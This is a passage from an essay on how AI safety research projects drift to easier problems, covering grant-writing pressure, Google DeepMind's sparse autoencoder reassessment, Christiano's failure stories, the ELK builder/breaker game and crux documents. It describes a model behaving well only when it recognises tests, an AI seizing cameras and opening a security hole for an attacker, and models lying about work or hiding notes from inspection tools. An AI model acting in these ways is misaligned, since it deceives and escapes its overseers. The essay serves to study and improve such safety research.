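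*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) contains a completed sheet that is closer still to the lie-detection project. The paper proposes checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other when nobody can verify whether they are true. The sheet connects this with deception through a "natural assumption" that lying for a purpose is harder for an AI system than honestly reporting what it believes. Because the assumption is written down, a reader can dispute it, for example by objecting that a capable liar might stay consistent or that an honest model might contradict itself by mistake.

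But researchers can complete the sheet without saying how anyone would test such an assumption. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers consider stating what would change their minds, which is close to naming a test, and it might be worth making this compulsory. The lie-detection team would then have to write something like "we would stop calling this a deception detector if it missed most spontaneous lies", which would probably lead someone to ask whether the team had checked.

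Hendrycks and Mazeika also object to requiring a direct chain from research to a particular failure. They argue that accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, and that good research can reduce risk indirectly, for example by making safety features cheaper or improving an organisation's attitude to safety. A strict theory of change would leave out these benefits. Such benefits do exist, and the sheet has a separate question for them, but a drifted project can nearly always claim some. Even if the lie-detection team's classifier never caught a spontaneous lie, the team could say it had improved monitoring tools and encouraged others to work on deception. It would be safer to list indirect benefits separately, so that they aren't accepted in place of the missing step.

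### Persuading a funder

MATS designed the 2024 plan to resemble an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances AI safety research. It wanted fellows to learn to explain their work "persuasively and tactfully" to funders, and they seem to have learned this. In the winter of 2023–24, 69% felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal at the start, and 82% felt confident by the end. MATS partly credited the plan for this change. The fund supported 30 of the 42 fellows who applied for the extension.

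A document used to win grants may not reveal a project's weakest step. A fellow who writes that instructed lies may have little to do with real deception gives the funder a reason to say no. Fellows do earn marks on the rubric for stating their assumptions and uncertainties, which partly offsets this problem, but they can earn those marks by admitting something harmless, such as not knowing how soon companies will adopt a detector.

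An applicant named Elizabeth describes this pressure in *Grant applications and grand narratives*. The Long-Term Future Fund and another funder, Lightspeed, asked applicants what impact their project would have on the world and how it would achieve that impact. Elizabeth usually applied for narrow projects, such as giving nutrition tests to vegans, and felt an urge to claim much more impact and certainty than was honest.

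A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund replied that most applicants seem to treat it as a simple question about expected consequences, and didn't recall anyone making this complaint before. That is only mildly reassuring, because people who give up on the form are unlikely to complain. A former grantmaker at Arnold Ventures, a large philanthropy, agreed with Elizabeth and thought such questions select for good bluffers.

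Another reader, who had been funded mostly by US government grants, had the opposite complaint. Those agencies required little reasoning about outcomes and, in this reader's view, funded whatever sounded good to people already doing similar work. That could be worse for catching drift than some exaggeration. If most researchers in a field use instructed lies, reviewers from that field may not question them, whereas a theory of change at least gives an outsider a chain of reasoning to examine.

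Exaggeration could also affect what applicants believe about their own projects, as one reader took Elizabeth to be saying. Hirt and Markman's experiments offer some support for this, since explaining why something might be true made it seem more likely. A theory of change explains why a project will work, so a team that spends eight hours writing a persuasive one may become more certain that its classifier detects deception, even if nobody exaggerated on purpose.

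Elizabeth suggested asking for a range of outcomes, from the 5th percentile to the 99.9th. Results would be worse than the 5th-percentile outcome only one time in 20. This is promising because it makes describing a bad outcome a routine part of filling in the form. The lie-detection team could write that, in the 5th-percentile case, its classifier recognises only lies that someone has asked for. That would describe the swap without appearing to criticise the team's own proposal.

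Applicants may also benefit from agreeing with reviewers about which risks matter. For summer 2026, MATS scored applicants from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) reports that 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by score were on at least one research group's list of preferred candidates, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. MATS considers the score a cheap and effective screen. It probably identifies people who have thought about AI risk, but relying on it heavily could exclude some of those most likely to tell a team it is working on the wrong problem.

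### Would Darwin have had a theory of change?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that theories of change suit the most important research. He was responding to Google DeepMind's change of approach to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He argued that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to predict how they will matter. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Asking for plans that produce results within ten years makes this problem worse. He thinks that such reasoning has steered a generation of AI safety researchers towards small improvements and away from trying to understand intelligence.

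Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the incremental work Ngo was criticising, so anyone who thinks such work can substantially reduce the risk should lean towards it. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the account of Google DeepMind's new approach, broadly agreed. He accepted that a radical new theory might reduce the risk even more, or might waste a lot of time. He and his colleagues had already conceded that the biggest insights may come from undirected exploration and that part of the field should pursue it. But they expected researchers, who enjoy it, to do too much of it even without encouragement.

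A third person agreed with Ngo about where discoveries come from, but pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. Ngo answered that the first AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, but the field dropped this aim when it began to pursue measurable performance. He admitted that such explanations are easy to find after the fact.

Part of the dispute turned out to be about wording. Ngo said he didn't think a complete understanding of intelligence was necessary to keep everyone from dying. He thought engineering work reduces the risk only with some luck and can also do harm, while Shah thought its overall effect was clearly positive. Neither side had data on how often projects with a theory of change succeed compared with projects without one. Famous examples can't settle this, because they leave out the people who followed their curiosity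 and discovered nothing.

Ngo's argument is strongest against using theories of change to decide what to fund. Detecting drift doesn't require a full theory of change. Darwin couldn't have said how his theory would affect the world, but he could have said that he wanted to know where species came from. A basic researcher could likewise write down the question and what would count as an answer, and leave the later steps blank. This check would still produce more false alarms than in applied work, because curious researchers often abandon a question for a better one. That justification is weaker for the lie-detection team, which set out to learn something specific about whether models deceive people.

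Ngo also gave an example of how a project's purpose could drift. Researchers might try to stop models from behaving differently during tests because they want to fix misaligned models. Over time, their aim could become producing evidence to convince politicians and the heads of AI companies. A theory of change wouldn't necessarily expose this drift, because convincing politicians is a respectable goal and each step towards it may follow logically from the last.

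## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind: a team reassesses its own measure

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working to improve its scores on a measure that its members later decided was a poor guide to what they wanted to know. The new approach that Richard Ngo objected to came out of that disappointing year. Unlike the lie-detection team, this team is real, and it has described its mistake in public. Failed experiments seem to have changed its mind more than any structured exercise did.

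### Rewriting a model's activations

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers can't easily interpret these numbers because a single one rarely corresponds to a single concept. They train a sparse autoencoder, a separate and simpler network, to rewrite the list in a more readable form. It has a large dictionary of patterns called latents (about 131,000 in some of the team's versions). For each list of activations, it selects a few latents, gives each one a strength, and adds them together to approximate the original list.

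Training reduces the sum of two costs:

(squared reconstruction error) + λ × (number of active latents)

The reconstruction error is the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term keeps the description short, or "sparse", and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team hoped sparse autoencoders would give it a readable version of any activation. Ideally, each latent would stand for one concept, so a researcher could see that a model was representing, say, the Golden Gate Bridge or the option of deceiving the user.

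But nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so the team couldn't check the latents against one. It could measure the reconstruction error for a given number of active latents, so a new design that lowered the error without activating more latents looked like progress.

A design can improve on this measure while becoming harder to interpret. Suppose one latent stands for "starts with E" and another for "elephant", so the word "elephant" activates both. The autoencoder can activate one fewer latent by building "starts with E" into the "elephant" latent. The reconstruction is just as good and the description is shorter, but the first latent now means "starts with E but isn't the word elephant". Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, gives this as an example of the nonsensical concepts autoencoders create, but adds that researchers can fix the problem with effort.

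An earlier Google DeepMind progress update listed the team's two main goals as doing more basic science on sparse autoencoders and scaling them to larger models. A team could achieve both goals without learning whether the autoencoders were useful. Building them also took a lot of resources. According to Wiblin, those for the Gemma 2 family of models required 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as GPT-3.

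Nanda called the measures "pretty mediocre" in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the 2025 post came out. The measures did at least give the team a number to improve. He doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

### Losing to a simpler method

The team then asked what it could do with the technique. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the main test in a 2025 progress update. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with hard problems, such as detecting whether a model is faking good behaviour, the technique should already make something new possible. They wanted a task that other people cared about and that they could score objectively and describe without mentioning interpretability. They also chose one on which they expected autoencoders to do well.

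The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer anyway. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

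Smith and colleagues compared a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations, with a detector that used only a few of the autoencoder's latents. They expected the linear probe to do well on familiar prompts. They thought the latents might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

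| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Perfect (1.0) | Almost perfect (0.999) |
| One latent | Failed to fit even the training prompts | Below the linear probe, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Each score is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers had predicted the opposite result on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

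In another test, the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations instead of the activations themselves. With the original autoencoders, the probe's performance fell by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on the new ones. The autoencoders were evidently discarding some information that mattered for the task, and an overall reconstruction error doesn't show which information is missing.

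The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked their data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned up this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. The cleanup probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

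Smith and colleagues found the results disheartening but didn't think they justified a change of direction on their own. Other projects had also found that autoencoders did poorly at related detection tasks, at making models forget things and at steering their behaviour. Given all these results, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still recommended them for investigating mysterious behaviour.

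One of those projects was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simpler methods across many datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they really wanted autoencoders to win. They repeatedly believed promising results at first, but the gains disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare with. A team could easily stop at the promising result, especially after a year of work on the technique.

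### Would success change your mind?

In the December 2025 post, the team says that it made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster if it had measured its work with proxy tasks. It now recommends starting with a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, and pairing it with a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. For example, the goal could be detecting deception in future AI systems, and the proxy task could be catching current models that lie in natural settings, such as when someone asks whether they faked a test.

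The post also gives a test for choosing a proxy task. Researchers should ask whether succeeding at the task would make them believe they had made progress towards the goal, and choose a different one if it wouldn't.

Some invented numbers show why reconstruction error does badly on this test. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that autoencoders are on track to make models readable:

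| Result | Chance of it if they are on track | Chance of it if they aren't | Researcher's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error falls | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| Latents beat the linear probe on new jailbreaks | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| Latents lose to the linear probe | 50% | 90% | 19% |

Training a network to lower an error usually lowers it, whether or not the latents mean anything, so the first result hardly changes the researcher's mind. Google DeepMind similarly says that a perfect reconstruction would be fantastic but is unrealistic, and that it isn't clear what a lower but still imperfect score means. The team couldn't say what goal the measure served.

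With these numbers, losing once to the linear probe leaves a 19% chance that autoencoders are on track, which is discouraging but not decisive. Four independent failures of the same kind would lower it to about 4%. The real failures were not fully independent, because *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* mentions that Kantamneni and colleagues did their work in Nanda's own group of MATS fellows.

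The case only partly fits the definition of problem substitution, because the team presumably knew all along that reconstruction error was a proxy. Its mistake was to spend months reducing this error without finding out whether it was a good proxy. Nanda also recalls wondering whether the work was helping, though he may remember the doubt as clearer than it was.

### Critics first, then failed results

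Outside critics had raised the central objection before 2024. In 2023, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticized Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might help, arguing that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), published that December, is a long written conversation in which Nanda's critics urged him to prioritise projects that did something useful and to compare the results with other methods. One participant also criticised a measure closely related to the team's, the share of a model's performance that survives when researchers replace part of the model with their explanation of it. On that scale, GPT-2 Small, an old and weak model, is already most of the way to GPT-4, so an explanation could score very well while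 leaving out everything that makes GPT-4 more capable.

Nanda agreed that the field's work wasn't yet useful for anything outside interpretability, and he was keen to find practical projects for the people he supervised. Even so, his team spent the following months on reconstruction error. Someone had thought of the objection, said it, and got at least partial agreement from Nanda, who ran the team. Those were the first three of the four steps from an objection to a changed project, and the fourth, changing the project, took about another year.

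The failed experiments seem to have changed the team's mind. The team says it would have struggled to reach its conclusion with any confidence without studying proxy tasks. But critics may have influenced the decision to run those experiments. In the post, the team thanks several of them, including Greenblatt, for making its points earlier. It also thanks Rohin Shah, a co-author of the progress update, for being right about many of them well before the rest of the team. Smith and colleagues say they ran the experiments because they had invested heavily in autoencoders and couldn't tell how well the autoencoders worked. The team doesn't credit a premortem, an appointed devil's advocate or a theory-of-change review in any of these accounts.

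This is moderately encouraging for critics, since an objection that achieves nothing at first may still lead to an experiment later. It also suggests asking for an experiment along with the objection, because the team found it easier to act on a table of scores than on an argument it had already partly accepted.

### One team's account of itself

The public record supports the basic story. The 2023 conversation predates the disappointing results, so hindsight can't have influenced the criticism in it. The earlier progress update shows the team's aims at the time, and the later one reports experiments that anyone can examine.

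No one can tell from the record how 2024 would have gone with a different measure. The team thinks it would have learned much faster, but it might have tested worse autoencoders, found that they failed, and wondered for months whether better ones would work. Some of the early research also answered the reasonable question of whether the technique would break down on large models, and showed that it didn't.

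The team had a reason to tell the story as it did, because a wasted year supports the post's argument that other researchers should adopt the new approach. Nanda also contributed to nearly every account of the episode, so the agreement among those accounts is weaker evidence than it seems. Hindsight bias may also have affected readers. One commenter called the outcome entirely foreseeable, although this commenter reportedly had such doubts years earlier and left interpretability off a list of research priorities because of them.

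A single case also can't show how often this happens. A team that never tests its measure has no failure to write about.

### Proxy tasks can drift too

A team may come to care about its proxy task just as it cared about reconstruction error. The post accepts this objection and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

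The harmful-prompt test was itself an imperfect proxy. The researchers already knew what they were looking for and had thousands of labelled examples, conditions that suit a linear probe best. Nanda later concluded that autoencoders are pretty good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but lose to simpler methods when researchers already know the concept. Smith and colleagues came to doubt whether even an ideal autoencoder should have won. If they are right, the loss was weaker evidence than the invented numbers above imply. Still, the test taught them something about when to use autoencoders that they hadn't learned from a year of lowering reconstruction errors.

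A case the team admires shows how easily a measure can stop tracking what it is meant to measure. Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. A less suspicious team might have accepted the 0%. The 8% also needs checking, because the subtraction could have had side effects.

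The team recommends that researchers regularly red-team their own work by asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, what they would miss by watching only the proxy, and what happens on a different kind of data. If the proxy stops tracking the goal, they should change it. The team also recommends a time limit, ideally two weeks, for projects that start from curiosity. When the time is up, the researchers should look for a proxy task and preferably talk to someone outside the project. They can extend the limit once.

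These are sensible habits, but the first works only if the people who chose the proxy notice what is wrong with it. The time limit wouldn't catch a project that started with a bad proxy task, because it applies to projects that haven't found a proxy task yet.

Other critics doubt that practical tasks are the right measure. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers can measure understanding directly, for example by replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from a written explanation and checking whether the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, which leaves plenty of room for progress. On this view, the team's mistake was to use a weak measure of understanding when it could have switched to a stronger one. One commenter replied that a person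 could never fully understand such a detailed system, and that a more modest aim would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach.

yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, worries that a team trying to serve both aims will end up serving only the number, and thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to moving the metric. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) suggests a way to combine them, which is to choose a task that nobody could do well without learning something important about the model's internal structure. Predicting what a model will do from its activations is one example. This is a stricter requirement than the team's own test, because it also asks whether there is some other way to succeed.

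*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes much the same argument for curiosity as Ngo did, but its example is Galileo, who had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky. A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the major scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed and edited the essay, and the new version is easier to reconcile with the team's advice.

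Supporters of proxy tasks disagree about which ones to use. Some would rather build artificial models with the traits they expect in future systems, such as awareness of being tested, because a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. The reply in the comments on the post was that artificial models are fine for testing one narrow prediction, but that researchers who explore them freely may only discover quirks of how they were built.

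Both approaches have continued. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of autoencoders and related tools, within weeks of the post, and researchers pursuing the more ambitious goal were still publishing on it in June 2026. The post describes projects that went well under the new approach but doesn't compare them with similar projects run the old way.

The lie-detection team could try the post's test in month ten. If the classifier never missed an instructed lie, would the team believe it could detect whether the model deceives its users? The new engineer would probably say no. The people who built the dataset might well say yes, because they have come to equate the two, and nothing in the test would show that they are wrong. The question about a different kind of data is harder to settle by opinion, because answering it requires finding lies that the team didn't ask for.

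## Failure stories, crux documents and internal critics in alignment groups

The Google DeepMind team spent much of a year improving its scores before experiments showed that its measure was poor. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tries to reject weak ideas before anyone builds them by describing how each one could fail. Other alignment researchers write down the beliefs their conclusions depend on, and Anthropic employs a team to attack its own safety work. Christiano's failure stories are probably the best suited to revealing that a project has switched to an easier problem, because each story must describe a way the original goal goes unmet.

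### One round of Christiano's method

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes how he alternates between proposing algorithms and looking for ways they could fail. He thinks of a training algorithm that might stop an AI system from deceiving people and resisting correction, then looks for a plausible story in which the system does those things anyway. One such story is enough to reject the algorithm, even if the events in it are unlikely. He also rejects an algorithm if it would leave the system unable to compete with systems trained with less care.

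A premortem also makes people explain an imagined failure, but the team usually does it once and then patches the plan. Christiano goes round again with each new algorithm. One of his rounds went like this:

1. He proposes training a system to predict what its cameras will show after any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system picks the actions that it expects to lead to the best-looking video.
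2. He tells a story in which the system understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that quietly gathers resources, takes over the cameras and shows a fiction more attractive than any real outcome. The raters like the video, so the system carries out the plan.
3. He adds detail to see whether the story holds together. The system might change some configuration files, which creates a security hole that people can't recognise, and then send a harmless-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. Nothing in this contradicts what he knows about the world, so he rejects the algorithm, though he isn't certain the failure would ever happen.
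4. He proposes a new algorithm, in which AI assistants help the raters by pointing out consequences they missed.

In the next story, the assistants fail too. The system may learn about events that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running, through a search too large to divide into pieces that assistants could handle, so the raters would still see only an attractive video.

The first algorithm solves an easier problem than the one Christiano started with. It finds plans that look good to people, and those plans are mostly good as long as nobody tampers with a camera. A researcher who tested it only in ordinary conditions might never see a difference, but the story describes a case in which a bad plan looks good.

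### Builders and breakers

ARC later made the two jobs into roles. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a case where it fails. The example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The researchers want to add a "reporter" that truthfully answers questions about what the system knows, such as whether the diamond is still there.

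The builder's first proposal is very close to what the lie-detection team did. Nobody can reliably label the hard cases, in which a clever plan has fooled the people watching. So the builder trains the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hopes it will be honest in the hard ones too.

The breaker then describes two reporters this training could produce. One translates the system's internal information into an answer. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

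| What happened to the diamond | Reporter that translates | Reporter that imitates a viewer |
|---|---|---|
| It is there, and viewers can tell | "Yes, it's there" | "Yes, it's there" |
| Somebody took it in plain view | "No" | "No" |
| Somebody swapped it for a fake that looks perfect on video | "No" | "Yes, it's there" |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, so both reporters get perfect scores. Christiano and colleagues claim only that training might produce the bad one. Under their rules, that is enough for the breaker to win unless the builder can show that the scenario is implausible. A builder who loses has to come up with a new method.

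Two of these rules help against drift. First, to win, the breaker has to argue that the system understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer, and knew the answer was wrong. These points all concern the diamond, so a high score on the training data doesn't help the builder. Second, a builder who loses has to start again. Most practices leave the last of the four steps from an objection to a changed project to goodwill. Medical journals, for example, printed letters about missing outcomes but corrected almost nothing. ARC's researchers could ignore their own rule too, but they had at least decided beforehand what a successful objection would lead to.

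On the lie-detection team, the breaker could say that the classifier has learned to recognise when a model is playing a part. This works on every lie in the dataset because the model was acting in all of them. In the breaker's story, a model then tells a user that it has tested some software when it hasn't, and the classifier labels the answer honest because the model isn't acting. The lead has to explain why this couldn't happen or change the training data, and she can't just assert that all lies are alike. Luikham's results suggest that the story is too pessimistic, since the best classifier trained on instructed lies caught most spontaneous ones, but it would have led the team to the right experiment, which is to test the classifier on spontaneous lies.

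The game works only if the builder promises to solve the original problem. If the builder offers "a classifier that recognises lies told on request", the story about the software isn't a counterexample, because the classifier did what the builder promised. A team that had drifted could play ten rounds about odd phrasing and new models and end up with a robust solution to the easier problem. The team should therefore copy the winning condition from its original proposal, for example that a user is deceived and the classifier misses it.

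One researcher can play both roles, so the breaker is often role-playing. Role-played critics did worse than sincere ones in Nemeth's experiments. Sincerity may matter less here, because a counterexample is equally good whoever thinks of it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Whose stories count as plausible

Rohin Shah liked the method but asked how Christiano knew when a story was convincing enough for him to go back to looking for an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't.

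Shah thought that one story could then rule out every algorithm, because there is always some way to fill in its details. In the story, the designers overlook some situation, and the model learns a rule of thumb that works in all the situations they considered but fails in the one they missed.

Christiano answered that he does start from stories like this, but then tries to say what the rule of thumb is and why its failure would be a disaster. Sometimes the details contradict each other and he drops the story. He can't fill in everything, so after a limited number of attempts he accepts a story that still seems possible. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah said he was questioning only his own ability to apply the method, not its value.

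One of Christiano's examples illustrates this checking. He was considering a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts what the cameras record. In his story, the AI system simulates everything atom by atom, and nothing in its predictions connects the atoms to things people care about. He then noticed that the story was impossible as told, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer. But a version with a simpler, still alien model of the world survived, and he went back to working on the proposal. Anyone could have followed the argument about the computer, but he relied on his own judgment to decide that the second version was realistic enough.

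The people who built the dataset will probably find the story about acting far-fetched, while the new engineer finds it obvious, and the method gives the team no way to tell who is right. But the lie-detection team can check the story by collecting some lies and examining them, which Christiano mostly can't do because most of his stories are about systems that don't exist yet.

Christiano's own history suggests that a good failure story can take a long time to have an effect. Shah recalled that early critics had doubted whether assistants could help people supervise a translation if they knew only one of the languages. He thought the later story about events off camera was mostly a clearer version of the same objection. Christiano remembered first discussing the translation example in about 2016. Until mid-2017 he thought the approach might work without too many big changes, but by early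 2018 he had decided that it needed more fundamental additions. He attributed the delay partly to a move into applied work, which left him less time for theory, and said he had also been unsure exactly what a safe system had to do. The objection was therefore available for a year or two before it changed his mind, much as the critics of sparse autoencoders had to wait for the Google DeepMind team.

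### When the worst case is the wrong target

One reader commented on Christiano's post with a list of standards for accepting a method, ordered from lax to strict. At the lax end, a lab accepts a method if somebody can tell a story about how it works, which is roughly what a theory of change provides. A stricter lab looks hard for failures and accepts the method if failure isn't the most likely outcome. Christiano accepts it only if he can't think of any plausible failure. An even stricter standard would require a written argument that the method can't fail, based on concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

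Christiano has practical reasons for his choice. Thinking of one failure is often quicker than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice. He can also use very simple cases, because a method for the worst case has to work in those too. Christiano and colleagues also fear that a method designed for AI systems about as capable as people could fail soon after systems overtake them, leaving little time to find another.

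He put the chance of finding an algorithm that survives every plausible story at 25 to 50%. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experimental work would matter, so he wanted both kinds of research to continue in parallel. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, every strategy ARC had thought of by then had a counterexample, and the situations in those counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice."

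A researcher who aims at the worst case may therefore be working on a harder problem than necessary. This can also lead away from the target, though it isn't problem substitution. TurnTrout, commenting on Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, complained that the game encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a tiny, contorted set of solutions.

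TurnTrout gave the example of an AI system that gets a reward for approaching a diamond. A breaker objects that it might learn to care about the reward instead of the diamond. In TurnTrout's experience, people then conclude that training this simple can't work and design something far more complicated. They could instead study the conditions under which the system would learn the wrong thing, partly through experiments on current models. Demski replied that the rules already allow this, since the builder can answer an objection by running a test. But he admitted to a bias against such tests, because he doubts that results from today's systems carry over to much more capable ones. TurnTrout accepted that the complaint was about how people had played the game, or how TurnTrout remembered them playing it.

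Demski also describes a milder version, in which the builder claims only that a method will probably work. The breaker then needs a counterexample that is likely enough to matter. If a plan fails only when ten coins all land tails, its 1 in 1,024 chance of failure might be unacceptable for a plan to avert a catastrophe. If it fails only when billions of coins all land tails, the builder could ignore the risk. This version suits the lie-detection team, because a company can use a detector that misses some lies as long as the company knows roughly how many.

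Demski addresses drift more directly when he recommends playing the game on the whole problem of AI risk before choosing a part of it, since a solution to one part may not fit into any overall plan. ARC narrowed its problem in stages, from safe AI in general to getting truthful answers about what a system knows, and then to matching the system's concepts with human ones. It explained each stage in writing, so readers can check its reasoning, but a breaker who joins at the last stage and hears only about concepts has no particular reason to check the earlier stages.

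### Three cruxes for the lie-detection team

A crux document lists the beliefs underlying a plan that would change the plan if they turned out to be false, whereas a failure story challenges the plan from outside.

A double crux is a crux shared by two people who disagree. Suppose the lead thinks the detector is useful because instructed lies resemble other lies, and the new engineer thinks it is useless because they don't. Each would change sides if she changed her mind about the resemblance, so they can test the resemblance instead of arguing about the detector. Double cruxes can be hard to find. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptical and concerned groups mostly chose different questions as their best cruxes.

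The lie-detection team's document might contain these entries, with invented numbers:

| Belief | How sure the team is | Observation that would change the plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie told on request is like one the model tells unasked | 80% | The classifier catches fewer than 30 of 40 spontaneous lies | Collect spontaneous lies before doing anything else |
| Spontaneous lies are too hard to collect and label | 70% | Two people manage to label 40 in a month | Train on spontaneous lies |
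| Activations reveal more than the wording of an answer | 90% | A classifier that reads only the answers does as well | Stop using activations |

The third column matters most, because it commits the team to a result before anyone has seen it. Forty lies are enough to test the first entry. If the classifier catches 90% of spontaneous lies, and the lies are independent, it would catch fewer than 30 of the 40 in about one test in 700. If it catches only half, it would catch 30 or more in about one test in 900. The team also needs to set a limit on false alarms, since a classifier that labels every statement a lie would catch all 40.

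If the test instead came out in the team's favour, the team could report evidence that instructed lies are a reasonable proxy task for distinguishing lies from honest answers.

A team that has drifted without noticing would probably leave out the first entry, for the same reason it wouldn't write that claim on a whiteboard. The second is easier to come up with because it only records why the team made a decision in month two, which people may remember even if they never thought of the decision as a change of problem. Anyone who reads in month ten that spontaneous lies were too hard to collect may wonder why the team wanted them. The third entry is a good crux, but the team could settle it either way and still be studying instructed lies.

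### Cruxes about AI risk and cruxes about a project

Most of the cruxes that alignment researchers publish concern AI risk in general. *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, a post that invited readers to contribute their own, defines a crux as a claim that a person thinks has between a 5% and a 95% chance of being true. Learning the answer must also shift the person's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by at least 5%. The post's examples include the year in which AI reaches human level and whether AI systems will tend to seek power.

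Some readers answered in detail. One was a little under 90% confident that the strongest models would remain easy to correct, and would become much more worried if they didn't. Another reader, who thought interpretability was doomed, might reconsider if a tool that explained one GPT model also worked on the next without much extra effort. This reply is unusual because an interpretability team could test for that result in its own work.

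The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compiled a much longer list and concluded that the debate has no compact central disagreement. People differ on many questions that affect each other.

These lists can help people understand why they disagree about AI, but they do little to reveal drift. The lie-detection team could double its estimate of the chance of catastrophe and keep training the same classifier. It could also leave that estimate unchanged after learning that the classifier misses most spontaneous lies, a finding that should end the project in its current form.

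A discussion can get closer to the choice of problem. In late 2022 the AI company Conjecture invited people from AI companies, research groups and funders to debate alignment. *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* describes the format as a written debate of about two hours, with a moderator where possible to help participants find their cruxes. Christiano took part that December, opposite Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour.

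Alfour first worried that alignment researchers get too little feedback to know whether they are making progress. Christiano disagreed, and thought that researchers could study much of the danger in the laboratory beforehand. Alfour replied that methods tested there might fail once a model could, for example, keep notes on the internet, where tools for inspecting the model wouldn't find them. By the end, one of their main cruxes was what researchers have to align. Alfour feared that they would align a single AI system, which would then become part of a larger, unaligned combination of systems and tools. Christiano broadly agreed that several standard techniques wouldn't help with that danger, though he doubted some versions of it.

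This crux is about the target problem. Alfour thinks aligning one system is an easier problem than the one that matters. Getting from a general argument about feedback to this crux took two people who really disagreed and a fair amount of back and forth. But Conjecture's retrospective doesn't mention either of them changing his research as a result.

Fear of speaking up also hindered this project, this time between organisations. Participants could edit the transcripts or veto publication, but many people who wanted to join couldn't get their employers' approval. OpenAI strongly advised one of its researchers not to publish a discussion that had already taken place. Conjecture paused the project, partly because it had taken so much time. A private document about one project should meet less resistance, since nobody has to defend it in public.

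The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, has started collecting other people's cruxes. Its *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer* is a searchable table of about 39 posts from two online forums, dated April 2024 to April 2026. Each entry names the crux, or what would change the author's mind, and explains why researchers might be able to investigate it. The table took an hour or two to make with AI help, and The Unjournal warns that coverage is patchy and that some entries will need correcting. So the small number of posts isn't good evidence that researchers rarely write down their cruxes. The table could be more useful to someone choosing a new project than to a team ten months into one, because it doesn't track what the authors did next.

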